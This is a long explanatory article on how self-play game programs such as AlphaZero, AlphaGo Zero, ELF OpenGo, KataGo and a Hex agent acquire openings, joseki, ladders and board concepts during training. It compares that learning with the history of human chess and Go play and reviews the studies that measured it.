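AlphaZero settled on fewer opening moves as it trained, whereas human players came to use a wider range over the centuries. Nearly all the earliest recorded games began with 1.e4. In the early twentieth century 1.d4 became more popular, followed by the more flexible 1.c4 and 1.Nf3. The 2016 analysis found that the shares of the main first moves fluctuated between 1900 and 1960 and then became steadier.

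The different starting points help explain these opposite directions. A network with random weights gives every move about the same probability, so its entropy starts near the maximum, and any preference it acquires will lower it. The early human figure is so close to zero that it had almost no room to fall. The human record also starts long after people began playing chess. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) traces the game to India in the sixth century and its modern rules to the fifteenth. The players of 1475 had inherited a good deal from older forms of the game, and whatever beginners tried before that is lost.

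The levels of entropy are not strictly comparable either, partly because AlphaZero's training deliberately adds variety. For the first 30 half-moves of each self-play game (15 by each side), the program chooses moves at random, favouring those that the search visited most. Random noise is also mixed into the prior from which the search starts. The network learns from these games, so it keeps a little probability on every move. If a network that would otherwise always play 1.e4 had a quarter of its probability spread evenly over all 20 possible first moves, its entropy would be 1.80 bits, almost as high as the modern human figure, although it has only one preferred move. The real effect is probably smaller, because the search gives few visits to bad moves.

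The human entropy figure pools the games of many players. If half of all players always opened with 1.e4 and the other half always with 1.d4, the entropy would be one bit, even though no individual ever varied. *Quantifying human performance in chess* (2022) avoids this problem by calculating entropy separately for each player, using fast games from the website Lichess, which would be a fairer comparison with a single network. Even then, a person's recorded move comes after some thought, whereas the prior is the network's output before any search.

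The order in which particular moves became popular is more informative than the entropy. People relied on 1.e4 for centuries before 1.d4 became popular, whereas AlphaZero adopted both in the same short period of training.

### The burst of opening knowledge

For about the first 25,000 steps, the network's prior over opening moves stays roughly uniform. It then changes quickly, and by 60,000 steps it reflects much of basic opening theory. McGrath and colleagues found that 1.e4 went from one move among many to an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of training. They also found that the combined probability of Black's four best-known replies to it, 1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6, rose in the same window from 20%, the uniform share for four of 20 moves, to 80%.

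One per cent of training still involves many games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero with a run of 44 million games over 700,000 steps. At that rate, 10,000 steps correspond to about 630,000 games, several times the number in the whole human sample.

Some of the network's early preferences did not last. After 1.e4 e5, the probabilities of 2.Nf3 and 2.d4 both rose quickly, but the probability of 2.d4 soon fell and 2.Nf3 became the standard move. Human players often object to 2.d4 because Black can exchange pawns and then, when White's queen recaptures in the middle of the board, gain time by attacking it with a knight. The network may have dropped the move for the same reason, but nobody has tested this. Studying only the final network would miss the early rise of 2.d4, and dating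 each move by when its probability first rose would count 2.d4 as learned even though the network later dropped it.

The network did not start learning openings until 25,000 steps, when it had largely learned what the pieces are worth. McGrath and colleagues suggest that a sensible opening brings a tangible advantage only after that. While both sides are giving away pieces almost at random, a slightly better first move has little effect on the result, so the training games contain hardly any evidence in its favour. Once the players can keep and use a small advantage, the same move wins more games. If this is right, learning piece values is a soft prerequisite for learning openings.

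The number 25,000 has no special meaning for chess. Play improves as newer copies of the network take over the self-play games, and the copies had changed 25 times when familiar openings started to become more common. As with the concepts, McGrath and colleagues expect the onset to shift if the copies changed more or less often. Their results don't show how far it would shift, or whether piece values and openings would shift together.

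The 2017 preprint covers a wider range of openings. Silver and colleagues took the 12 that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and plotted the share of AlphaZero's self-play games that reached each one as training went on. AlphaZero found all 12 without human examples and played each frequently at some stage. Because these games were played with search, they are weaker evidence about the network alone than the later study of the prior. The list also includes only openings popular with people, so the plots can show that AlphaZero rediscovered human openings, but not how often it played openings that people had never taken up.

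Silver and colleagues then had AlphaZero play a 100-game match against Stockfish from each of the 12 positions, and it won every match convincingly. It could evidently play well from openings it chose less often, which suggests that its preferences among good openings reflected fairly small differences.

### Two answers to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that protects Black's pawn on e5. Black's traditional reply is 3...a6, a pawn move that makes White retreat the bishop or exchange it for the knight. In the Berlin defence, Black instead plays 3...Nf6, attacking White's pawn on e4. McGrath and colleagues compared the priors, after a million steps, of four training runs that differed only in their seeds.

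| Training run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin defence) | 3...Bc5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |

Two runs settled on the Berlin and two on 3...a6. Averaging the four would give the Berlin 49% and 3...a6 45%, a split that matches none of the individual networks. Treating the runs as one player also makes the choice of reply look less predictable. Counting only these two replies, the average entropy of the individual runs is 0.29 bits, while the entropy of the four pooled together is 1.00 bit.

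McGrath and colleagues find the split unsurprising because opening theory sees no major difference between the two replies. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, all moves that preserve the draw are equal in value, and one can score better than another only because of later mistakes. Results from AlphaZero fit this belief. Tomašev and colleagues found that the advantage of moving first nearly disappeared when the program had more time per move. White scored 54.1% in games at the end of training, 51.8% when the program had a second per move, and 50.8% when it had a minute.

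AlphaZero was also trained on nine variants of chess, each with a small rule change. The networks seemed to consider fewer openings in variants with fewer draws, as expected if a wide choice of openings depends on many moves being about equally good.

Near-equality explains why either reply could win out, but a network might also have divided its probability evenly between them. The way AlphaZero searches offers a possible reason why it did not. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

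$$Q+c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

*Q* is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the move's prior probability, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *c* is a constant. If two replies have the same *Q*, the search balances their second terms, so it visits them roughly in proportion to *P*. A prior of 60 to 40 produces visits of about 60 to 40, and the network then trains to match those visits. Apart from the added noise, nothing pulls the two replies back towards an even split, so an accidental lead can persist or grow. A network that mostly plays the Berlin also gets more practice in Berlin positions and may learn to play them better, which would raise the Berlin's *Q* too. McGrath and colleagues did not test this account. One test would be to continue training a checkpoint from before the split with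 several different seeds.

When one move is clearly better, *Q* corrects any accident of this kind. The runs therefore all rate 1.e4 above 1.f3, which weakens the king's position, and they all shift rapidly from a uniform prior to familiar openings. The seed seems to affect only the choice between moves that lead to nearly equal results.

First moves in chess are hard to rank from engine games. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) had a weakened version of Stockfish play 290 games from each of ten first moves at each of three strength settings. A different move came first at each setting, but the differences were consistent with chance. In simulations where the true winning rates of the ten moves had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the leader after 290 games per move was the best move only 44% of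 the time. Identifying the best move 80% of the time took about 5,000 games per move. They also tried the same number of games on Connect Four, where the centre column is the first player's only winning start. It won 22.5 percentage points more often than the other columns, a difference the test detected easily.

Stockfish does not learn between games, so the study by Flick and colleagues concerns only the noise in the results. AlphaZero plays far more games than that study used, but its play changes as it plays them. A reply may do well at 40,000 training steps because of a weakness that the network no longer has at 80,000.

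Four runs are also too few to estimate how often training leads to the Berlin. Two out of four runs is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 93%. The AlphaZero that Tomašev and colleagues trained on ordinary chess also strongly preferred the Berlin, though it could be one of the same four networks. In 2017, Silver and colleagues printed two games in which AlphaZero played Black against Stockfish, and it chose the Berlin in both. But they selected these games as examples, and the two games share their first six moves on each side.

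Human players long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black than 3...a6. Opinion changed after Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000, and it became one of the most fashionable defences at the top level. The AlphaZero runs that settled on the Berlin did so soon after mastering the basics. This is better evidence against historical recapitulation than the entropy figures, because it concerns a specific judgement that people took a long time to revise. However, it is a single example, and Kramnik was one of the researchers who chose it. The two runs that settled on 3...a6 ended with the move that humans had traditionally preferred.

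### How players copy one another

Human players also have to choose between moves of similar strength, and they can see what everyone else is playing. *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess* (Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman, 2023) treats openings as a cultural practice that people pass on, and describes several changes of taste that had little to do with a move's objective strength. In the eighteenth century, declining a gambit (an offer of material in return for an attack) could seem ungentlemanly. Lappo says in Stanford University's *Study reveals how cultural factors influence chess move choice* that players of the time would reject even an obviously winning move if it looked cowardly. They also rarely opened with 1.d4, but by the world championship match of 1927, almost every game was a Queen's Gambit Declined (1.d4 d5 2.c4 e6). The "hypermodern" players of that era preferred to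 control the centre with pieces from a distance before committing their pawns.

To measure copying, Lappo and colleagues analysed 3.45 million games from 1971 to 2019 between players rated 2000 or higher. Their baseline assumes that each player picks a random game from the previous year and repeats the move. If people played move *i* in *x* of last year's *N* games from some position, the expected number this year is

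$$E[x_{i,t+1}]=N_{t+1}\,\frac{x_{i,t}}{N_t}$$

A move's share then changes only by chance, like the frequency of a gene that neither helps nor harms its carrier. AlphaZero's choice between two equally good replies would change in much the same way, as the network copies its own recent search results.

The full model allows players to depart from random copying. It gives each move a weight of

$$\alpha_i=x_i\,f_i(x_i/N)\,\exp(\beta_i\cdot y_i)$$

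and a move's expected share is its weight divided by the total. The function *f* raises or lowers the weight according to how popular the move already is. The list *y* contains the move's average result among all players, its average result among the top 50, and its popularity among the top 50. The coefficients β, which the researchers estimate from the data, show how strongly each of these affects the next year's choices.

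Lappo and colleagues fitted the model to three positions and found a different influence in each. After 1.d4, the two main replies, 1...d5 and 1...Nf6, tended to gain popularity when they were less common and lose it when they were more common, which the researchers interpret as a bias against conformity. The effect was small, shifting the probability of 1...d5 by at most 1.9 percentage points from one year to the next. In the Caro-Kann defence (1.e4 c6 2.d4 d5), players gradually abandoned a pawn exchange that had produced poor results. In the Najdorf variation of the Sicilian defence, reached after five moves, the quiet pawn move 6.h3 spread rapidly. Its success among the top 50 players predicted its later popularity with everyone else, which the researchers attribute to prestige.

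A bias against conformity would help explain why people keep several good openings in use while each AlphaZero run settles on one reply. A rare move has an extra advantage against human opponents, who may not have prepared for it. AlphaZero can't gain this advantage in self-play because its opponent is a copy of itself. But the evidence for this bias is not conclusive. If players' underlying preferences were stable and the yearly figures fluctuated around them, a year of high use would usually be followed by a lower one, and this pattern could appear in the model's results as players avoiding popular moves.

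The prestige result has another possible explanation. During the 2010s, strong engines introduced quiet pawn moves at the edge of the board, such as h3, in a variety of positions. Leading players often have teams who study engine suggestions, so they may have adopted 6.h3 first. Other players may then have copied them, or may have found the move later with the same engines. Game records alone cannot show which happened.

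The first move is less open to such influences. How often players chose each first move barely changed between 1971 and 2019, probably because nobody can invent a new one. Fashions changed faster a few moves into the game, in positions that players reached often enough to prepare for but that offered several good continuations. Most of the human change in first-move entropy therefore happened before 1971, and comparing only first moves misses much of what strong players have learned since.

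### What engines changed

Engines had been influencing human openings for years before AlphaZero appeared in 2017. Schut and colleagues observe that people learn from engines mostly by using them to analyze particular positions, and that players have also found patterns by studying AlphaZero's games. Top players' choices in some openings have become more uniform. Lappo and colleagues report that in the world championship matches of 2016, 2018 and 2021, the players answered 1.d4 with 1...Nf6 in all but one game.

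The next large change in the tools available to ordinary players came in September 2020, when Stockfish 12 added a neural network to its evaluation. It was free, ran on a laptop, and was roughly 130 rating points stronger than the previous version. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, argue that it also changed how people prepared. Players had sometimes doubted earlier engines' judgement in closed, strategic positions, but now they could take the recommended move as the best one and concentrate on understanding it.

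Ben-Moshe and Genesove looked for an effect in 3.9 million slow tournament games played between March 2015 and November 2023. About 24% of games were draws before the Covid pandemic, with no upward trend, and about 28% were draws from September 2021. The draw rate also rose by about four percentage points when the same two people met again with the same colours, so a change in who was playing cannot explain the increase. After the pandemic, two players rated 2000 drew about as often as two players rated 2144 had before it.

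These results are consistent with better opening preparation, but they don't show that openings caused the change. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had the results of the games but not the moves, and they didn't know who used an engine. The release also came during the pandemic, when tournaments largely stopped and players may have changed their habits in other ways. Lappo and colleagues' data include the moves but end in 2019, so they can't show whether players drew more because they had converged on the same openings.

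## Go: corner sequences, ladders and human opening theory

Go players, like chess players, have game records going back centuries, and they have catalogued their openings corner by corner. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and stones never move once placed. The empty points next to a stone or a connected group are its liberties, and a player who fills the last of them captures the stone or group. At the end, each side scores the points it occupies or surrounds. White moves second and gets a bonus (komi), usually 7.5 points.

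Play normally starts in the corners, where two edges of the board already form part of a territory's boundary. Players name a corner point by its distance from those edges, so the 4-4 point is on the fourth line from both. Joseki are corner sequences that players accept as fair to both sides. Often one side takes secure territory and the other builds a wall facing the centre. The wall's value depends on the rest of the board, so a player who has memorised many joseki still has to choose the right one.

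### AlphaGo Zero's first three days

AlphaGo Zero, the immediate predecessor of AlphaZero, was the first version of DeepMind's Go program to learn without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a run of about three days and 4.9 million self-play games, and gives the following dates.

| Hours of training | Play |
|---|---|
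| 3 | Captures stones greedily, much like a human beginner |
| 10 | Favours a corner sequence with a weak move |
| 19 | Shows the basics of life and death, influence and territory |
| By 24 | Beats a network of the same design that learned from human games |
| 36 | Outperforms AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 |
| 47 | Favours the 3-3 invasion |
| 70 | Plays a balanced game with several battles, which White wins by half a point |
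| 72 | Beats AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 |

"Life and death" concerns whether a surrounded group can avoid capture. In a 3-3 invasion, a player takes the 3-3 point underneath an opponent's stone on 4-4. The invader usually lives in the corner with a small territory, and the opponent gets a wall. This sequence was already a common joseki among professionals. AlphaGo Zero later dropped it for a new variation, and by the end of training it favoured several sequences that professionals had not known.

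Training hours depend on the hardware, so games are a better unit. If AlphaGo Zero played at an even rate, 10 hours correspond to about 680,000 games and 47 hours to about 3.2 million. It was already stronger than AlphaGo Lee about 11 hours before it favoured the 3-3 invasion, so its choice of corner sequence was still changing after it had surpassed the best human players.

In this table, "favours" means only that a sequence was more frequent than any other corner sequence during one round of self-play, which is how Silver and colleagues selected the sequences. Judging by the scales of their charts, no favourite exceeded a frequency of 3.5%. This count also gives short sequences an advantage, because every further move is another chance to deviate. The weak move at 10 hours was probably the one labelled as the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board, where a stone has only two liberties.

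The team also followed five joseki from professional play, including the small avalanche, the knight's move pincer and "attach and draw back". They dated each one by its first occurrence in self-play. Plaat presents this timeline as a progression from beginners' sequences to advanced ones, but a first occurrence is the lowest possible threshold for onset. None of the five exceeded a frequency of 0.4%, and one stayed below 0.0025%, or one in 40,000. Self-play deliberately includes some random variety, as in AlphaZero's chess training, so a joseki this rare could turn up once by luck, long before training made the program more likely to play it.

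The descriptions of play at 3, 19 and 70 hours are each based on one published game. They plausibly depict a beginner, a competent player and an expert, but the team chose the games and nobody scored them blind.

By the end of the run, the network's first choice matched the professional's move in 49.0% of test positions. The network that had learned from human games matched 54.3% but was a much weaker player. *AlphaGo Zero Patterns*, a collection on the Go website 361points, has an example of the difference. In one common opening, White usually replies with a quiet knight's move. In two games against AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Zero instead placed a stone in direct contact with a black stone and made a living group there, but this strengthened Black outside.

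### Ladders

A ladder is one of the first tactics that beginners learn. Suppose a white stone has one liberty left. White extends, which gives the group two liberties, and Black fills one of them. This exchange repeats in a zigzag diagonally across the board until White reaches the edge and loses the whole group. If another white stone is already in the path, White connects to it and escapes, and Black is left with a long line of weak stones that White can attack from both sides.

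The result can therefore depend on one stone at the far end of the board. Each diagonal step takes four moves, so a ladder from one 4-4 point to the opposite one takes 12 steps, or 48 moves. A person can work out the result by following the diagonal to see which stone it meets first, without searching through all the moves. Facebook AI (2019) notes that human players commonly look 30 or more moves ahead.

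Silver and colleagues found it surprising that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training" than other basic ideas, but they did not say when or describe a test. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) measured how ladder understanding developed in *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero for Go. The program trained for 1.5 million steps on about 20 million self-play games, and an earlier prototype beat four leading professionals 20 games to 0.

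The team collected 100 difficult ladder positions and counted the program's mistakes on them throughout training. Ladder play improved while the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights, stayed constant. It got worse after the team lowered the rate, then recovered. Because of this reversal, no single point in training marks when the program learned ladders. Mistakes persisted late in training, and raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced them but did not eliminate them. The test used only difficult positions, so it gives little indication of how often the program misread easy ladders.

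Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right bias for ladders and end up memorising particular situations. Each layer of such a network passes information only between neighbouring points, but distance alone can't be the obstacle, because a 20-block network has 39 of these layers, enough to carry information across a board 19 lines wide.

A more likely problem is that following a ladder means repeating the same step many times. Each layer of the network applies one rule everywhere on the board, which suits local patterns that can occur anywhere, but every layer has its own weights. The network would therefore have to learn the rule for the next step separately in many layers, while a person learns it once and reuses it.

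Search does not easily make up for this because it relies on the network to evaluate each new position, so errors in judging half-finished ladders affect the search too. Self-play may also supply few examples, since players who expect to lose a ladder don't start it. The ELF OpenGo measurements are not enough to separate these causes.

KataGo avoids much of the difficulty of learning ladders. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained it from random play, and it overtook ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its network receives the stones and a few hand-made Go features, including marks for stones that a ladder can capture, which a conventional search finds before the network evaluates the position. Wu also added global pooling, which feeds averages and maximums over the whole board back into the network, and this considerably improved the later stages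 of training. Pooling gives the network information about distant parts of the board but not the locations of things there, so it could not trace a ladder's path by itself.

KataGo's ladder inputs change the order of learning. Before any training, a linear probe could read from the input whether a ladder captures a stone, just as one can read the number of pieces from AlphaZero's chess input. The network still has to learn how to use this information, but the concept itself has no onset in KataGo, whereas it came late in AlphaGo Zero and stayed unreliable in ELF OpenGo. Because all three play the same game, the late arrival of ladders depends on the kind of learner and its input rather than on the rules of Go.

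This does not prove that convolution was the cause. A direct test would train one network with the ladder inputs, one without them, and one that reuses the same weights from layer to layer. Ladders aren't the only long-range problem. *Updates and a New Run*, a post from Jane Street, where Wu developed KataGo, lists large-scale fights and certain unusual shapes as known weaknesses of otherwise superhuman programs.

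Researchers have shown that superhuman Go programs can still have gaps in basic knowledge. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites ELF OpenGo's difficulty with ladders and the opponents that other teams designed to exploit KataGo.

### Does the opening come last?

In chess, AlphaZero began to prefer familiar openings only after it had largely learned what the pieces are worth. Tian and colleagues expected a similar order in Go, and their reasoning applies to any game with a single reward at the end. When the network is random, search gives reliable information only in the last few moves, where it can reach the final score. Once the network has learned to judge those positions, search can use its judgement a little earlier in the game, so knowledge should gradually spread backwards to the opening.

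They tested this by measuring how often the developing network agreed with their prototype, and with professionals, on moves 1–60, 61–120 and 121–180. Agreement on the first group lagged, as they had predicted. But agreement on the other two rose at almost the same rate, although they had expected the last group to lead. They also traced the lag in the opening to overfitting early in the run, when the network overrated White's chances, Black resigned too soon, and the training games became less varied.

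The comparison has two other weaknesses. Tian and colleagues call moves 121–180 the endgame, but games on a full-sized board often last more than 250 moves, so the agent may have learned the real endgame first without the comparison showing it. The opening also offers more reasonable moves, which limits how often two good players will agree. For that reason alone, a fixed threshold for agreement would make the opening appear to be learned later.

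A newer study approaches the question from the program's errors. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, start from the observation that people review the positions where they went wrong, while AlphaZero begins every game from the empty board. They score each position by its regret,

$$R(s_t)=\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t}^{T}(V_i-z)^2$$

where *V* with subscript *i* is the search's value for the move it chose at step *i*, *z* is the result of the game, and *T* is the last step. Regret is high when the program misjudged its chances from that position onwards and went on misjudging them for much of the game. A memory holds 100 high-regret positions, and about half of all self-play games start from one of them. As the program learns to judge a position, its regret falls and others take its place.

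With the same number of training positions, this method ended an average of 77 Elo points above ordinary AlphaZero across 9 × 9 Go, Othello and Hex. Using it for 40 more rounds of training also raised an already strong program's win rate against a version of KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary training raised it only to 70.2%.

The stored positions also show where in the game the program had most to learn. Early in training on 9 × 9 Go, the method favoured positions 20 to 39 moves into the game, which is the middle game on a board this small. Later it favoured positions closer to the opening, and the same shift occurred in Othello and Hex. Tsai and colleagues suggest that stronger players reach complicated fights sooner. The program might therefore have been working on the same kind of fight throughout training but reaching it earlier in the game, which differs slightly from knowledge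 spreading backwards through the game.

The drift also depends on how the method selects positions. In the full version, an extra network ranks candidates, including positions that the search considered but that never occurred in a game. When the researchers removed this network and chose only from positions in actual games, they found no clear preference for any stage of 9 × 9 Go. They ran each experiment twice. The result is good evidence about which positions are useful for this method, but weaker evidence about the order in which ordinary AlphaZero learns.

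In one of the stored Go positions, White could win only by creating a seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones. The program's win rate from that position rose from 47% to over 90% within a few rounds of practice, and its win rate from a different position with the same structure rose from 47% to 85%. The network could evidently learn the idea quickly once it came up often enough, much as an early AlphaZero checkpoint learned late chess concepts from a few examples. Restarting games from unfinished ladders could show whether ladders are also learned late because they come up too rarely.

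### What recurs from program to program

AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo, KataGo and Leela Zero, an open-source program that ran on volunteers' computers, all learned by self-play with tree search. Unlike AlphaZero's chess runs, which repeated one experiment with different random seeds, these programs were trained in different setups. AlphaGo Zero's two published runs used networks of different sizes, and KataGo changed the inputs, training targets and board sizes. Leela Zero is not fully independent because, as Wu notes, it also trained on ELF OpenGo's games. If those two programs share a habit, Leela Zero may have learned it from those games.

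AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo, which have similar networks, both had trouble with ladders. Both also chose the same moves as professionals about half the time. AlphaGo Zero matched 49.0% of professional moves after three days, and a larger version matched 51.3% after 40 days. ELF OpenGo levelled off at about 46% on a different set of games, played from 2011 to 2015, before professionals could have copied AlphaGo. It reached that rate by step 125,000, about a twelfth of the way through its run, but did not match the strength of the prototype that had beaten professionals until roughly step 1,000,000. Most of its later improvement therefore did not make its moves more like those of professionals.

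Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's progress as smooth, whereas ELF OpenGo's strength varied a good deal from one checkpoint to the next. This may be partly because a new AlphaGo Zero network took over self-play only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the current best, a test ELF OpenGo did not use. How smooth progress looks also depends on how strength is rated. Between steps 300,000 and 400,000, games among all ELF OpenGo versions showed a decline that did not appear in a rating based on each version's results against the one before it. This can happen when play is nontransitive.

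Among joseki, the 3-3 invasion is the best candidate for a preference shared by different programs. DeepMind (2017) described an early 3-3 invasion as one of AlphaGo's novelties six months before it announced AlphaGo Zero. That version of AlphaGo, known as Master, had learned first from human games. Master and AlphaGo Zero thus arrived at the same corner sequence from different starting points, though they came from one team and shared a network design. Go players report that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo also favour the early invasion, but this is based on their experience rather than measured frequencies.

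Master seldom played pincers, which attack an approaching stone from its other side. Uberdude (2017), in the Go forum discussion *AlphaGo Zero*, looked through 20 games between Master and AlphaGo Zero and found that AlphaGo Zero pincered much more. One resulting corner sequence, apparently new to professional play, occurred in eight of the games. AlphaGo Zero took the same side of it every time and won seven of the eight.

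Uberdude thought the results suggested that AlphaGo Zero's evaluation of the sequence was probably closer to the truth. However, AlphaGo Zero won 89 of its 100 games against Master, so it would be expected to win about seven games out of eight even if the sequence made no difference. The fact that both programs kept entering the sequence is more telling, since each must have evaluated its own side as acceptable. As with the two replies to the Ruy Lopez in chess, strong programs can settle on different moves when the choice has little effect on the result. Another player in the discussion wondered whether the long thinking times in these games had encouraged the pincers.

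### Human openings before and after AlphaGo

Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that it accumulated "thousands of years of human knowledge" in a few days. Much of that claim is fair, but the program did not learn entirely in the order humans do. After three hours of training, it captured stones greedily, much as a human beginner does, but a beginner is also learning ladders, which AlphaGo Zero took far longer to understand.

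A historical comparison is harder because humans did not all learn openings in the same order. For centuries, Chinese games began with two stones of each colour already on the 4-4 points. Japanese players started with an empty board and mostly took other corner points, such as 3-4, until Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru developed their "New Openings" in the 1930s and made the 4-4 point much more prominent. The 3-3 invasion requires an enemy stone on 4-4, so its usefulness depended on these customs. Komi, the points White receives for moving second, became standard only in the twentieth century, whereas AlphaGo Zero played with it from its first game.

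Some moves that players associate with AI predate it. *alphago self-analysis by fan hui*, another forum discussion, traces one such contact move to the 1930s and describes others as foreshadowed in the new openings of that decade. AlphaGo's 3-3 invasion was new in its timing. Conventional theory held that a player should wait, because the invasion gives the opponent a wall, which is most valuable while the board is still empty, but AlphaGo invaded within the first few moves. The 47-hour date in AlphaGo Zero's timeline does not show when it began invading this early, because the count covers corner sequences at any stage of the game.

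Professionals soon took up some of these moves. In *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, a forum discussion of DeepMind's published opening analyses, one contributor recalls that the Japanese professional Kono Rin copied a "crude" bump from one of AlphaGo's games. The same contributor asked a professional about another of AlphaGo's corner moves, which looked ugly enough to invite ridicule. The professional's study group had already examined it and concluded that it was better for White than the old joseki, partly because White gains a forcing move later. Two anecdotes can't show how many players changed or how quickly, but they suggest that professionals sometimes worked out why a move was good before they adopted it. Counting how often the move appears in their games would not reveal this.

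## Hex: search uses a concept before the network does

The dates for AlphaZero's chess concepts come from its network alone, while most of those for Go come from complete programs that also search. Researchers studying the board game Hex tested an agent's search and its network at the same checkpoints, so their results show whether a skill appeared first in the search or in the network.

Hex players take turns placing a stone of their own colour on an empty hexagonal cell of a diamond-shaped board. Each player owns two opposite sides of the board and wins by joining them with an unbroken chain of stones. Stones are never moved or captured. The game cannot end in a draw, because a player can only block the opponent completely by connecting their own two sides. The first player wins with perfect play.

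### Bridges, ladders and dead cells

The simplest pattern is the bridge, in which two stones of one colour do not touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of these cells, the owner connects the stones by playing in the other. In the strategy guide *Hex*, Seymour calls this kind of pattern a template, a set of stones and surrounding empty cells that the opponent cannot cut even by moving first, provided that the owner answers.

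Larger templates give their owner more replies. In the span, one key cell joins the two sides of the pattern. If the opponent plays anywhere else in the template, the owner takes the key cell. If the opponent takes the key cell, the owner replies with a stone that forms two bridges at once. Edge templates connect a stone to the side of the board. The smallest has a stone on the second row with two empty cells below it, and a stone in either cell completes the connection.

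Hex also has ladders. The attacker pushes along the second row, threatening to reach the edge with every move, and the defender has to block each move on the first row. If this continues across the whole board, the blocking stones form a winning chain for the defender. The attacker can reach the edge if a friendly stone, called a ladder escape, is already further along the ladder's path. Without one, the attacker can sometimes create an escape by placing a stone that also makes a second threat, since the defender cannot answer both.

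Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested an AlphaZero-type agent for nine concepts. Four are interior templates (the bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span). The others are edge templates, ladder escapes, bottlenecks (a formation that leads to ladders), dead cells and captured cells. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever player fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player, because that player can answer an opponent's move there with one that makes the cell dead.

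The researchers call a concept short-term if using it is enough to win the game. A bridge is short-term when it is the last gap in a chain from side to side, and long-term when it stands alone in the middle of the board and may help later.

### Testing the network and the search

The agents came from Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), a study of how playing strength depends on computing power and board size. The main agent plays on a 9 × 9 board, has eight layers of 512 units, and searches 64 positions per move. Playing first, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. The first player can always win, so the agent must have made a losing mistake in each game it lost. Lovering and colleagues describe 21 checkpoints from its training, but their supplement lists 20.

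Unlike the networks in AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, Jones's networks are fully connected, meaning every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They receive the board as a list of cells, with no indication of which cells touch, and have to learn this from play.

For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated about 2,500 boards, with and without the pattern. To make a board with the concept, they placed the template somewhere on the board and added random enemy stones. For boards without it, they used the same numbers of stones but scattered those that had formed the template. They then used linear probes, as in the chess study, to tell the two kinds of board apart.

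As a control, they moved every cell's contents to another cell, using the same random rearrangement for all boards. The shuffled boards contain the same information, but the patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. They report selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones. If a probe classifies 90% of real boards and 70% of shuffled boards correctly, its selectivity is 20 percentage points. This control suits a fully connected network particularly well because, before training, such a network is not biased towards any arrangement of cells, so selectivity should start near zero.

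The behavioural tests check whether the agent can use a concept to win, with 100 boards for each concept. For the bridge, the researchers place two black stones with empty cells A and B between them, then connect one stone to each of Black's sides. They extend white chains from White's sides up to the same gap and add a few random stones to make the position legal. White then plays A. If Black replies at B, Black completes the chain and wins. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes B and wins. On a board with 50 empty cells, a player moving at random would pass the test 2% of the time.

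A test gives a clear result only when the position is forced, because training rewards the agent for winning but not for winning quickly. In one position from the supplement, three bridges guaranteed Black the win, but the agent took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. When Lovering and colleagues left out the white chains, so that Black could win more slowly, the agent passed fewer tests, although some of the moves they counted as failures were probably good.

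Dead and captured cells need a different test because the agent should not play in them. The researchers let the agent play on from a position containing such a cell and checked whether it ever filled the cell. Even at the end of training, it did so in about a quarter of tests. This may again be because a wasted move does no harm in a game that is already won.

### The order of events

The search first developed a partial preference for the right move. Lovering and colleagues measured this by counting how often the search scored that move more than one standard deviation above the average for all legal moves. The search then began to choose the right move outright, and the network's own policy followed. Performance on the tests improved about halfway through training, and the agent could use the bridge reliably about 60% of the way through.

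Lovering and colleagues interpret the early preference as "pre-conceptual" information that later turns into a usable concept. However, part of the gap between the preference and the correct choice comes from the lower threshold for counting a preference. If the scores followed a bell curve, about one move in six would score more than a standard deviation above the average, whereas only one move in 50 can rank first. A move that ranks first will nearly always pass the lower threshold too, so the preference could hardly have appeared after the correct choice.

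The early information does not seem to be about the board's layout. The researchers compared the weights that the network's first layer attaches to each cell to see whether neighbouring cells had similar weights. This measure began to improve only about halfway through training, after the first gains on the behavioural tests, and the match was nearly complete by the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints. The search could win some of the tests before then because it applies the rules of Hex exactly and does not need the network to work out which cells touch. The network may also have stored the layout in later layers, which this measure does not cover.

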